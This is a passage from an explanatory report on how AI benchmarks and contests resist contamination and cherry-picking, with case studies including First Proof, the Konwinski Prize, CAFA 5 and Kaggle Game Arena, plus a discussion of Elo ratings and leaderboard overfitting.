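For the third batch, ProofCouncil used several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. It solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the other three scores as four, three and zero.

First Proof also introduced negative marks, so that leaving a problem blank would score better than submitting a wrong proof. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one gains, for example, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Anthropic's entry, a harness called Siege, left five of the ten problems unanswered.

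Referees now scored correctness, writing and credit to earlier work separately. They found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. But a harness did not always help. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), another entry, MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved at most four problems, fewer than the model solved alone.

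The rise from June to October is better evidence of progress than any comparison with February, because First Proof ran the June and October tests under similar rules. But, as with the AIMO contests, the two sets of problems may not have been equally hard. Running the October systems on the June problems would help to check this, although the June solutions are now public and the systems could have seen them.

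Jiang and colleagues, who include most of the UCLA team whose harness passed five problems in June, report that their new system, Ansatz, passed all ten of the same problems. However, nine of the proofs were accepted by an AI verifier, which Jiang and colleagues warn is different from validation by experts. The tenth pass was for a partial answer to the coin problem. The results also include searches that the team continued after the first run.

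Ansatz may have solved Guth's problem, which no system solved in June. But the team's score doubled when it ran the test itself and had an AI mark the proofs, and the results do not show how much of the increase came from a better system. Having the June referees mark the new proofs, mixed with other proofs and with the names removed, would be a good way to find out.

### The olympiad supplies new problems but does not run the models

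The International Mathematical Olympiad gives students six new problems every July and four and a half hours on each of two days to solve them. A jury keeps the problems secret until the exam, so a model that attempts them immediately afterwards cannot have memorized the answers. But the olympiad is a contest for students, and AI developers have usually run their own models on the problems.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, after their models solved five problems. Both companies ran unreleased models on their own computers. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the olympiad's coordinators, who also mark the students' work, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its proofs.

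The coordinators were more independent, but they could judge only the proofs they received. Google DeepMind noted that their review did not cover its system or processes. Neither company published a complete record of its attempts. If Google DeepMind's model had done badly, the coordinators would have known, but the public might not have. OpenAI had no such arrangement with the olympiad and could have kept a failure private.

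MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich that tests models on recent competitions, ran five public models on the same problems. For each answer, a model wrote 32 attempts and chose the best one, which human judges then marked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 31%, or about 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. MathArena published the low scores along with the best one. The companies' unreleased models were probably much stronger than the public ones, so these results don't show that the companies had exaggerated.

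RedNote's model did even better in 2026, with full marks. NVIDIA published the recipe for its Nemotron system, so its method is easier to examine than OpenAI's was in 2025. But anyone who repeats the run now will be using problems whose solutions are online. A stronger test would be to freeze both systems before the 2027 olympiad and have an outsider run them once, after agreeing to publish the scores whatever they are.

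### Control without secrecy

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists five weaknesses in the usual evidence about AI and mathematics, four of them from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Developers announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the cost and the number of attempts, and the amount of human help is unclear. Parts of the solution may already have been in the literature. Different models are rarely tested on the same problems.

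Using new problems addresses only one of these, and only partly, as Schwartz's paper shows. The other four depend on who runs the test and what they publish. A developer could address most of them by announcing its plans in advance, running its model once and releasing every log, but outsiders would still have to trust that it had not run the model earlier. The June test required less trust because the organizers had the only copy of the problem file until the run began.

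Adamczewski and Bloom's own test shows that an organizer can also run a test without secret problems. They chose 68 public problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026, so no known solutions could leak. Each model worked alone with a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, or about two, and the other four models solved none. The test used a fixed list and reported every result, including the failures, which a company's announcement might have left out.

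## The Konwinski Prize: test tasks collected after entries close

The Konwinski Prize, a contest for programs that repair software, used problems that did not exist when teams entered. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity, announced it in December 2024 and offered $1 million of his own money to the first open-source AI that solved 90% of the problems. The winner of the first round solved 7.5%.

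### From bug report to test task

The contest adapted SWE-bench, the larger collection from which OpenAI compiled SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and users report bugs in posts called issues.

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows 29 February 1900. A programmer finds that the code treats every fourth year as a leap year, corrects it, and adds automated tests that expect 28 days in February 1900 and 29 in February 2000. The organizers turn this into a benchmark task by giving an AI system the user's report and the old code but hiding the new tests. A repair that treated no century year as a leap year would fail the task, because it would pass the test for 1900 but not the one for 2000.

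SWE-bench publishes its test set, so anyone can train a model on the answers. Konwinski (2024), in *Konwinski Prize*, points out that keeping the set secret would not have helped much, because the issues and code come from public projects that most models train on anyway. His contest dealt with this by changing the order of events:

1. Teams built programs from open-source code and models whose parameters anyone can download. They submitted them to Kaggle by 12 March 2025.
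2. Kaggle froze the entries and accepted no new ones.
3. Over about three months, the organizers collected new GitHub issues, using a modified version of the software that had built SWE-bench.
4. Kaggle ran the frozen programs on the new issues. Each program had four NVIDIA L4 processors, as in the 2025 AIMO contest, and roughly four to six minutes per issue.

The last step has to happen offline because the human-written fixes are on GitHub by then, and a program with internet access could copy them.

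The total prize money could range from $100,000 to $1,225,000, depending on the scores. Albergotti (2024), in *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems*, reports that the top entry would receive at least $50,000 even if it scored below 90%. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (2025), Konwinski reports that the first round had 616 teams.

### Why a later date is safer than a secret

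Nobody could have leaked the Konwinski Prize's test issues before the entry deadline, because nobody had written them yet. When a secret task already exists while teams are building their programs, its author or the organizer could leak it by accident.

Outsiders can also check that the test issues were posted after the deadline, because GitHub shows the date of every issue. They need to know which issues the organizers used, but the organizers can publish the test after scoring it, since the next round will need new issues anyway. With ARC's private set, outsiders have to trust the organizer's account of who has seen the puzzles.

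A team could still gain an advantage by finding undiscovered bugs in many projects, teaching its program the repairs, and reporting the bugs only after the deadline. This would probably not be worth the effort, because it would work only if the organizers chose those issues. The organizers choose the test after receiving the entries, so they need to fix their selection rules in advance to show that they didn't favour anyone.

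A new issue can also resemble an old one, as Schwartz's First Proof problem resembled his published theorem. A model may have read an earlier fix for nearly the same bug, but a programmer who maintains the project has the same advantage, so new issues are still a reasonable test of software repair.

A faster method is to keep adding recent issues to a public benchmark. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes one such project, SWE-bench-Live, which collects issues and sets up the tests automatically. It can test a new model immediately, but outsiders then have to rely on the developer to say when the model's training data ends. Freezing the program before collecting the tasks avoids this.

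### 7.5% and the scores on SWE-bench

Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that Eduardo Rocha de Andrade won the first round with a score of 7.5% and received $50,000. Konwinski was planning another phase when the first round closed, but no one appears to have announced a winning score from a second round.

At about the same time, developers were reporting scores almost ten times as high on the public test. OpenLM's *SWE-bench* lists 72.6% for xAI's Grok 4, dated 9 July 2025. But the contest programs had been frozen since March, so a fairer comparison is with the best SWE-bench score in December 2024, which Albergotti gives as 55%. The gap is still 47.5 points. The two tests also differed in several ways.

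| | SWE-bench Verified | Konwinski Prize, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Already public | Collected after entries closed |
| Models | Any | Open models only |
| Hardware and time | Chosen by the developer | Four L4 processors, a few minutes per issue |
| Checking of tasks | 93 software developers | No comparable check announced |
| Wrong repair | Scores zero | Loses points |
| Best score | 55% (December 2024) | 7.5% |

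The leading closed models could not enter, and the largest open ones would not have fitted on the hardware, so Digital Watch's presentation of 7.5% as the result of "top AI models" is misleading.

Contamination probably explains only a small part of the gap. *BenchChecker* (2026) introduces a tool for finding contaminated tasks and recalculates the ten best scores on SWE-bench Verified without those tasks. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, which would reduce a score of 55% to about 48.5%. On harder issues, which would take a person between one and four hours to fix, all ten scores fell by more than 20%.

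On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, the largest drop was 55.9%. A drop that large would reduce a score of 55% to about 24%, still three times the winning score in the contest. These figures are rough, because the tool may miss some contaminated tasks and the tasks it removes may have been easier than the rest.

The issues themselves may have been harder. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, three people reviewed each task in that set to make sure the description was clear and the tests were fair. An unchecked issue can be impossible to solve from its description alone, like the task that required a parameter called "edit_only". But bugs that people report and repair within three months may be easier than average, because bugs that take longer to repair are left out.

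Large closed models can also do badly on issues from outside SWE-bench. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* cites a test on another collection of issues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 20.23%, GPT-4.1 solved 18.54% and o3-mini solved 15.94%. These models did not have to run on four small processors, so limited hardware cannot explain their low scores. But each solved at least twice the share that the contest winner did, so model size and the time limit may also have affected the contest results.

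### How a penalty lowers the number of repairs

As in First Proof's third batch, a wrong answer counted against a program, which could skip an issue to avoid the risk.

Suppose a correct repair gains one point and a wrong one loses one. A program that attempts all 100 issues and repairs 20 correctly scores 20 − 80 = −60. Another program attempts only the ten issues where its confidence is highest and repairs seven, so it scores 7 − 3 = 4 and wins. Under SWE-bench's scoring, the first program would have won, with 20% to the second's 7%.

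The winner solved 7.5% of the issues. With no penalty for guessing, the same program might have attempted more issues and solved more of them, so a direct comparison with SWE-bench is unfair. The penalty makes sense for software, though, because someone has to read every proposed repair, and a program that is wrong four times out of five wastes a lot of that person's time.

### Separating the explanations

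Because the test tasks were collected after entries closed, memorized answers could not have inflated the 7.5% score. Comparing it with SWE-bench scores doesn't show how much memorization inflated those scores, because the models, hardware, issues and scoring also differed.

The winning program had to be open, so other people could run experiments to help explain the gap. They could start by running it on SWE-bench Verified with the same hardware, time limit and freedom to skip issues. Most of the gap would come from the model and the rules if it solved about 10% there, and from the newness and difficulty of the contest issues if it solved 50%.

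Researchers could separate contamination from difficulty by comparing old and new issues from the same projects that took people about equally long to fix. A model that had memorized past fixes should do better on the old ones. They could also forbid skipping and see how many more issues the program solved. Running a leading closed model on the contest issues would show how much the choice of model mattered. Anyone who tries this now would need a model whose training ended before those issues appeared.

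Faulty tasks may have put the 90% target, and so the million-dollar prize, out of reach of any program. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified contain errors, even after checking. If a tenth of the contest issues had been impossible, a perfect program would have solved exactly 90%. The problem may be worse, since the faulty tasks OpenAI found in a later audit make up about 16% of the whole set, though a faulty task is not always impossible.

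### CAFA 5: known proteins, unknown functions

The Konwinski Prize used new questions and new answers, whereas CAFA 5 (Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation), a 2023 contest on Kaggle, needed only new answers. Biologists can often read a protein's sequence, its chain of building blocks, long before they know what the protein does in a cell.

According to Sculley and colleagues, the organizers chose proteins with known sequences whose functions no laboratory had yet established. Nearly 2,000 people in 1,625 teams predicted the functions. Months later, the organizers compared the predictions with the functions researchers had published since.

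Teams can study the questions in such a contest as much as they like, because there is no answer to look up. The organizer doesn't have to hide the proteins, but would have to hide maths problems, because a team with enough time could solve them by hand. Sculley and colleagues call CAFA 5 "reasonably leak-proof". It isn't fully leak-proof because a laboratory may know a result for months before publishing it, which would give an advantage to a competitor who worked there or had a friend who did.

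The organizers also had little influence over which proteins ended up in the test. Researchers don't choose proteins at random and may prefer those that are connected with a disease or easy to work with, so a team that does well on the newly studied proteins might do worse on the neglected ones. A prediction can also be correct about a function that nobody has looked for yet, and the organizers then have no evidence for giving it credit.

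### What the wait costs

Konwinski promised to announce the first winners on 11 June 2025, but the contest calendar CLIST lists 23 July as the end date. Teams had about three months to build their programs and then waited 19 weeks for the result. During the wait, they could not find out which of their ideas had worked or submit improved versions to Kaggle.

The best score on SWE-bench rose from 55% in mid-December 2024 to 72.6% in early July 2025, or about 2.6 points per month. At that rate, a program submitted at the deadline would have fallen about 11 points behind on the public test by the time the result came out in July. The 7.5% score therefore reflects what small open models could do in March 2025.

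A shorter wait would have produced fewer tasks. An issue becomes usable only after someone has fixed it and written tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. Many bugs stay open for months, and many fixes come without suitable tests. When scores are low, even a fairly large set of tasks yields few successes to compare. On 120 issues, for instance, a score of 7.5% means nine fixes, and two more or two fewer would change the score to 9.2% or 5.8%.

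How long an organizer has to wait for new test tasks depends on the subject. In the WSDM Cup, another contest that Sculley and colleagues describe, teams predicted which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and the organizers tested them on conversations from after the deadline. These examples accumulate quickly because people chat with AI systems all day. Examples of protein function accumulate more slowly, since establishing what a protein does can take a laboratory months or years.

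Each round also has a different test, so scores from two rounds are as hard to compare as those from two AIMO contests. The Konwinski entries are frozen programs, so the organizers could rerun an earlier winner on the new issues. CAFA's organizers could do the same only if they had the teams' programs as well as their predictions.

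## Kaggle Game Arena: models tested against each other

In Kaggle Game Arena, language models create new test positions by playing games against each other, so the organizers don't have to write tasks or wait for them. Kaggle and Google DeepMind launched the arena with chess in August 2025. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the organizers' account of their method, reports that they had ranked 39 models on ten games by November 2026. Google both hosts the arena and enters its own models.

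### Public rules, new positions

The rules of chess are public, but nobody can prepare for every position. Two players can make their first move each in 400 ways, their first two moves each in 197,281, and their first three each in about 119 million. By the twentieth move, two models are almost always in a position that neither has seen before.

Unlike Game Arena, ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules of its games and has no opponent. Another advantage of having opponents, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, is that the game gets harder as they improve, so models can't exhaust the test by reaching a perfect score.

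This argument is weakest at the start of a chess game. The Spectator notes that millions of games are online and that models have presumably learned from many of them. A model can therefore play its first moves from memory. If it has memorized a trap that wins the opponent's queen on move eight, it may win the game without working anything out. For this reason, tournaments between specialized chess programs often start games from assigned positions, and the programs play each position twice, switching sides.

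Simpler games could be easier to memorize. Checkers and Four in a Row, a version of Connect Four, are both solved. With perfect play, checkers is a draw and the first player wins Four in a Row. A model could have learned perfect play from published solutions. That doesn't seem to have happened in checkers, because games between models that played perfectly would all be draws, but the stronger models win most of their games against the weaker ones.

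### What a model sees and may do

SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025) describes the rules for the first chess event. The model received the position as text and replied with a move. It had no outside tools, so it could not consult a chess program, and it did not get a list of legal moves. If it named an illegal move, it had three more tries before it lost the game. It had 60 minutes for each move.

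Naming a legal move can be difficult because the model has to work out from text where every piece stands. A model that usually finds strong moves can lose by repeatedly trying an illegal one. Most games in the first event still ended in checkmate rather than disqualification, according to The Spectator.

Google has made the harnesses open source, so outsiders can check what the models see. This matters because the wording of the prompts can affect how well the models play.

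Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf in February 2026. The poker game is two-player Texas hold'em, in which each player has two hidden cards and both share five others. In Werewolf, a party game played entirely in conversation, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others, the villagers, must identify them from what everyone says and how they vote. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) presents it as a test of communication, teamwork and deduction from incomplete information.

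### The knockout and the ranking

The first event was a televised knockout tournament between eight models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes matches of up to four games, in which the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. The event therefore had at most 28 games, excluding any tie-breaks. OpenAI's o3 won, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*.

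Matches this short are poor evidence of which model is best. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of winning each game against any of its rivals. Ignoring draws, and with a fifth game to break ties, it would win a match 68% of the time. To take the title it has to win three matches in a row, which it would do only about 32% of the time.

Google called the event an exhibition and promised a separate ranking in which every model would play every other. It planned more than a hundred games for each pair. The first ranking had at least 40 per pair, according to a statement by the organizers that Chessdom quotes, which is still far better than a knockout. With 40 games against each of seven rivals, the model in the example would average 60%, give or take about 3 points.

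The organizers used the same arrangement in February 2026, when the top eight models on the poker ranking played a three-day streamed knockout with commentary from professional players. Kaggle scheduled the full poker ranking for release after the final. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both the chess and Werewolf rankings.

### How an Elo rating works

The arena reports most results as Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the score that each player should expect against the other, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is:

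```
E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest chess rating, 1,648, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1,437. Under the Elo formula, Carbon's expected score per game against Astra is 1/(1 + 10^((1,437 − 1,648)/400)), or about 0.77. Over 40 games, Carbon should score about 31 points to Astra's 9.

A given version of a model stays the same, so the organizers can fit all the ratings at once instead of updating them after each event, as is done for human players, who improve and decline. They look for the ratings that make the recorded wins, draws and losses most probable, a method known as the Bradley–Terry model.

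Expected scores depend only on the differences between ratings, so the organizers have to choose a zero point. In each game's own ranking, they give the weakest model a rating of 0. Carbon's 1,648 therefore can't be compared with a person's rating, or with the 3,544 that *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* gives for Stockfish 16, a specialized chess program. Putting the models on the same scale would require them to play opponents whose ratings are already known.

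The organizers accept that chess programs such as Stockfish are much stronger than the language models. Google wrote at the launch that these programs would beat every leading language model "without a doubt", and according to an announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), the models played "not very well atm!" The Spectator called the quality of play woeful. The organizers reply that Stockfish examines millions of positions per second and can only play chess, whereas the arena tests models not built for chess.

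That is a good answer if the goal is to compare language models with each other, since weak players can still differ greatly in strength. It is less convincing if the ratings are meant to measure strategic planning, because the winner between weak players is often the one that makes fewer simple mistakes. A model could improve a lot just by keeping track of its pieces.

### Ten games and 147,015 matches

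The ranking in the November paper includes 39 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Werewolf is not one of its ten games.

| Game | Aim | Matches | Highest-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Trap the enemy king | 8,838 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Checkers | Capture or block all enemy pieces | 9,470 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Four in a Row | Line up four tokens | 15,256 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Dots and Boxes | Draw lines to complete the most boxes | 12,020 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
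| Lines of Action | Join all of one's pieces into one group | 9,928 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Poker | Win the most chips over 100 hands | 29,932 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides of a board on which the opponent's stones are hidden | 12,314 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Bargaining | Divide items without knowing what they are worth to the other player | 28,326 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Word Association | Find a team's words from one-word clues | 9,612 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
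| Coin Game | Collect coins with a teammate, without talking | 11,319 | GPT-5.5 |

In most games a pair of models plays up to 40 matches, but the software stops early once the results show with enough confidence which model is better. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played almost all of the allowed matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 15%.

Plomecka and colleagues tested this shortcut on an earlier chess tournament, in which 18 models had played all 6,120 possible games. They replayed the tournament 200 times from the records, taking each pair's games in a different order each time. With 24% of the games, the software found the same top five models in every replay, but in 77.5% of replays it put the model that had finished second in first place. The full tournament had separated the top two by only 6.7 points, which is far too little to establish which was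 better.

Plomecka and colleagues also combine the ten games into one overall rating, giving each game equal weight regardless of how many matches were played. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. The same four models remain the top four if any one game is left out. Models added after 8 October, including Carbon, have no poker results.

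Carbon was first in six of its nine games and second in two, but it came last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes. The reason is unclear, but it wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model, so it may often have reached a limit on time or length. If so, the result is a poor measure of its skill at the game.

Two models' relative strength can vary widely between games, which an overall rating doesn't show. The overall ratings imply that Carbon would score about 60% against Claude Fable 5.2, but the separate ratings imply 87% in chess and about 0.5% in Dots and Boxes.

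### Why the opponents matter

A model's Elo rating can change when other models are tested, unlike a score on a fixed list of questions. GPT-5.5 led the overall ranking of 23 models with a rating of 311. After 16 more models joined, its rating fell to 284, although neither the model nor its harness had changed. The organizers had kept the average rating of 15 unchanged models fixed, so a shift in the whole scale doesn't explain the drop. Presumably some of the new models did better against GPT-5.5 than its old rating predicted.

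The models' ranking was more stable than their ratings. None of the 15 unchanged models moved more than one place relative to the others, so a reader can trust a model's rank more than its exact rating.

A model's rating also depends on which opponents in the pool it plays. In a simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and put it back, letting their software choose its matches. The three highest-ranked models ended up 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings. The software had quickly switched from lopsided matches to close ones, which pulled strong models' ratings towards the middle. This could not happen if a single number fully described each model's strength across all ten games.

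A single rating per model works only if results are transitive, meaning that if model A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. Suppose instead that A scores 80% against B, B 80% against C, and C 80% against A, as in rock, paper, scissors. If each pair plays equally often, all three average 50% and get the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% score in every pairing, when the actual scores are 80% and 20%.

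Now suppose B's developer enters a second, nearly identical version of B, and the two score 50% against each other. A now usually beats two of its opponents and usually loses to one, so its average rises to 60%. C's falls to 40%. A now leads the ranking and C is last, although none of the models has changed how it plays.

This can easily happen with language models, because companies often release several similar versions. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* finds that Elo ratings are sensitive to such redundant data and proposes a game-theoretic alternative that is not. The Werewolf ranking in February used an "equilibrium rating", apparently of this kind. The overall ranking still assigns each model a single strength value, which Plomecka and colleagues list as a limitation. They also tried six other ways of combining the results, and at least four of the top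 five models stayed the same each time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings in the earlier ranking, 247 and 243, but were stronger at different games. In their direct matches at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54, drew one and lost 13. Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches. It also did better at bargaining, with eight wins, 12 draws and two losses.

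These results show that strength at one board game is a poor guide to strength at another, and that a company could make either model look better by choosing which games to report. They don't prove that models beat one another in a circle within any one game. The most puzzling result is in Dark Hex, where the two models' ratings are almost identical but Opus 5 won 25 of 40 matches. A difference that large would occur fairly often by chance.

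### Playing the same cards twice

Some games favour one player from the start. The first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex, and in Four in a Row a first player who plays perfectly can't lose. The organizers therefore have both models in each pair play from each seat. In games with a random element, they also reuse the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate the deal.

In poker, this means each model gets the cards its opponent had the first time. Suppose A and B play 100 hands, and A wins 900 chips from the first seat, which gets much better cards. They then play the same deals with the seats swapped. If B also wins 900 chips, the good cards explain both results, and each model has one win. Without the second match, A would have seemed the better player.

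If B wins only 400 chips the second time, A finishes 500 chips ahead overall. But the ranking still records one win each, because it counts only who won each match. The organizers need many pairs of matches to detect such an advantage, which may be one reason they allow up to 200 poker matches for each pair of models.

Mirrored deals reduce the uncertainty in poker ratings by only about 10%, according to Plomecka and colleagues, roughly as much as playing a quarter more matches would. Much of the luck in individual deals has already averaged out over 100 hands, and mirroring can't remove the randomness in the choices of a model, which may bluff with a weak hand in one match and fold the same hand in the next.

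After almost 30,000 matches, or about three million hands, it is still unclear which model is best at poker. GPT-6 Astra has a rating of 439, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412, but their margins of error overlap. Under the rating formula, Astra's expected score against Sol is only about 53%.

### A new harness for eight models

On 28 September 2026 the organizers retested eight models with an updated harness. All eight gained between 21 and 101 points in the overall ranking. The scores of the 15 models they did not retest changed by between −27 and +19 points over the same period, so changes in the pool can't explain most of the larger gains.

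Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most from the new harness, rising from 46 points to 147. A 101-point gain means the model should score about 64% against the same model using the old harness. Claude Opus 4.6 had been 66 points behind GPT-5.6 Terra and was 33 points ahead after the update.

The harness affects the results here, as it did in ARC-AGI-3, and the update changed the order of the models. By November, 34 of the 253 possible pairs among the 23 models in the earlier ranking had swapped places, compared with only two of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models.

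The organizers deal with this by treating a model with a new harness as a new entry and replaying its matches. This keeps the two versions' results separate, but it can't correct conclusions that people drew from the old ranking. Five of the eight models were from Anthropic and none were from OpenAI, so the earlier ranking had probably made Anthropic's models look weaker than they were. Running several harnesses side by side and publishing a rating for each would show how much a model's rank depends on its harness, but it would multiply the number of matches.

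## How far the format prevents cherry-picking

Developers who test their own models can make their results look better by choosing which tasks, runs, settings or metrics to report, which contests to enter, and whether to publish at all. The organizers in the six cases removed some of these choices and left others to the developers.

| Choice | Where the format removes it | Where it remains |
|---|---|---|
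| Task | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3, AIMO, Konwinski: every entry faces the full set | First Proof, first batch: participants could report only their successes. Game Arena: a company can quote its model's best game |
| Run | ARC-AGI-2: private scores stay hidden until the end. ARC-AGI-3: one run per setting. AIMO: average of two runs. Konwinski: frozen programs. First Proof since June: one 24-hour run. Game Arena: every match counts | International Mathematical Olympiad: companies run their own models as often as they like |
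| Setting | ARC-AGI-2, AIMO, Konwinski: fixed hardware and time. Game Arena: the organizers' harness | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9% for the same model. First Proof: each team chooses its harness and budget |
| Metric | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3, AIMO, Konwinski: one scoring formula | First Proof: separate marks for correctness, writing and citations. Game Arena: ten ratings and an overall one |
| Contest | None | All six: NVIDIA could cite an olympiad gold for a model that did worse than gpt-oss-120b at AIMO |
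| Publication | Kaggle contests: a public ranking of all teams. First Proof since June and Game Arena: every score | International Mathematical Olympiad: OpenAI could have kept a failure private |

A developer can build 27 versions of a model, compare them on its own problems and enter the best one without cherry-picking. The score is still fair because the developer didn't use the hidden tasks to choose. Choosing the version by its score on the test itself is cherry-picking. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites evidence that companies tried up to 27 private versions on LMArena before making one public, and disclosed only the one with the best score. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would typically be about two standard deviations too high.

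A contest with hundreds of teams also lets the test pick the winner, but it does so in public.

### The best of a hundred equal entries

Suppose 100 teams enter a contest with 50 problems, and each team's program would solve 68% of all problems of that kind. A typical score is then 34, but luck changes the scores with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.68 × 0.32), or about 3.3 problems. If each program's luck is independent, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 8 problems above the typical score. The winner would then solve about 42 problems and look much better than the field, although all the programs are equally good.

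Picking the best score inflates the result, and the inflation grows slowly with the number of entries. The best of ten scores would be about 5 problems too high, and the best of 1,000 about 10.

Luck is correlated across real entries because they all face the same problems. If the organizers happen to write an easy set, every score rises, which doesn't help one team beat another. Programs built on the same open model also tend to fail on the same problems. Only the luck that differs between entries can decide who wins. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two entries, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 8 problems to just under 6, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to 4.

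Nitarach's repeated AIMO runs give a rough lower limit on how much chance can raise the top score. The same program's scores on the same 50 problems had a standard deviation of 1.7, so the best of 100 copies would score about 4 problems above their average. Averaging two runs, as the organizers did, would reduce this gap to 3. For entries with different designs, the gap should be somewhere between 3 and 8.

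These figures apply when many teams are almost equally good. A program far better than the rest would win without much luck, so its score would be only slightly inflated. The ARC and AIMO organizers could find out which case applies by rerunning the top ten programs on new tasks, since a lucky winner's score would drop back towards the others.

Readers of a contest result at least know how many entries there were and can allow for the effect of picking the best one, which they can't do when a company doesn't disclose how many runs it made.

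### What a leaderboard gives away

Adaptive overfitting can inflate scores much further, because teams use the scores they have already seen to decide what to submit next. In an extreme case, a team enters a contest with 100 yes-or-no questions on a subject it knows nothing about. It can see the questions but not the answers, and it submits 100 sets of random guesses.

Suppose a team submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions and sees each set's score. About half of the sets score above 50 by luck. The team keeps those and reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50, so each set is now right on about 54% of these questions. A majority vote of all 100 sets then gets about 79 questions right, but it would get only about 50 right on a new test of the same length.

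ARC and AIMO teams can't do exactly this, because they never see the hidden tasks and a random answer is almost always wrong. They can still keep whichever program changes raise their score, which exploits the same kind of luck more slowly.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that gives away less. Expressed in points, where higher is better, it works like this:

1. The organizer chooses a margin, for example 2 points.
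2. When a team submits an entry, the organizer calculates its score but doesn't show it yet.
3. If the score beats the team's displayed score by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

A team with a displayed score of 60 might submit entries that score 59, 61 and 61.5. It would see 60 each time, so it couldn't tell which was best. An entry that scored 64 would change the display to 64. The team with the random guesses would see the display change only a few times, so it would not know which sets to reverse and the majority vote would fail.

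Blum and Hardt prove a guarantee for this method. Let n be the number of test items and k the number of submissions. Whatever the team tries, the displayed score will very probably differ from the true score of its best entry so far by no more than an amount of the order of:

```
(log k / n)^(1/3)
```

If the leaderboard shows every score, the error can grow in proportion to √k, where k is the number of submissions. For a team that submits thousands of times, √k is much larger than log k.

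The proof relies on the displayed score changing rarely. With a margin of 2 points, a score between 0 and 100 can rise only about 50 times. The team's next entry depends on what the leaderboard has shown it, so few possible displays mean few possible entries. Each of those entries has a tiny chance of getting a misleading score, and the sum of these chances is still small.

The method doesn't guarantee accurate scores for entries that fail to beat the old score. Blum and Hardt accepted this limit because other researchers had shown that no practical method can score every entry accurately once there are more than roughly n² of them. They also prove that no leaderboard can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n). Even if a team plans all its entries in advance and ignores the scores, luck will raise the best entry's score, as it did for the best of the 100 equal programs.

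The guarantee is useful for large tests but almost useless for small ones. If the unknown constant is 1, the formula gives 4 percentage points for 1,000 submissions and 100,000 test items. It gives 35 points for the 189 runs that Nguyen and Trinh made on ARC's 120 semi-private tasks.

### How to climb the Ladder

A year later, researchers who run biomedical contests found a practical weakness. Each time the display changes, the team learns that its latest entry beat the previous best on the hidden data. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) shows how a team could use this information.

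One simulation used 120 samples with 1,000 measurements each, generated so that no measurement had any real connection to the outcome. The leaderboard used about a third of the samples. The attacker submitted 1,000 models, each using a single measurement, and noted which one last changed the leaderboard display. It kept that model's measurement, tried adding each of the other 999, again kept the one that last changed the display, and so on.

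After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed a prediction error of about 0.4 for the attacker's model. On new data, the model would have done no better than always predicting the average outcome, which gives an error of about 1.

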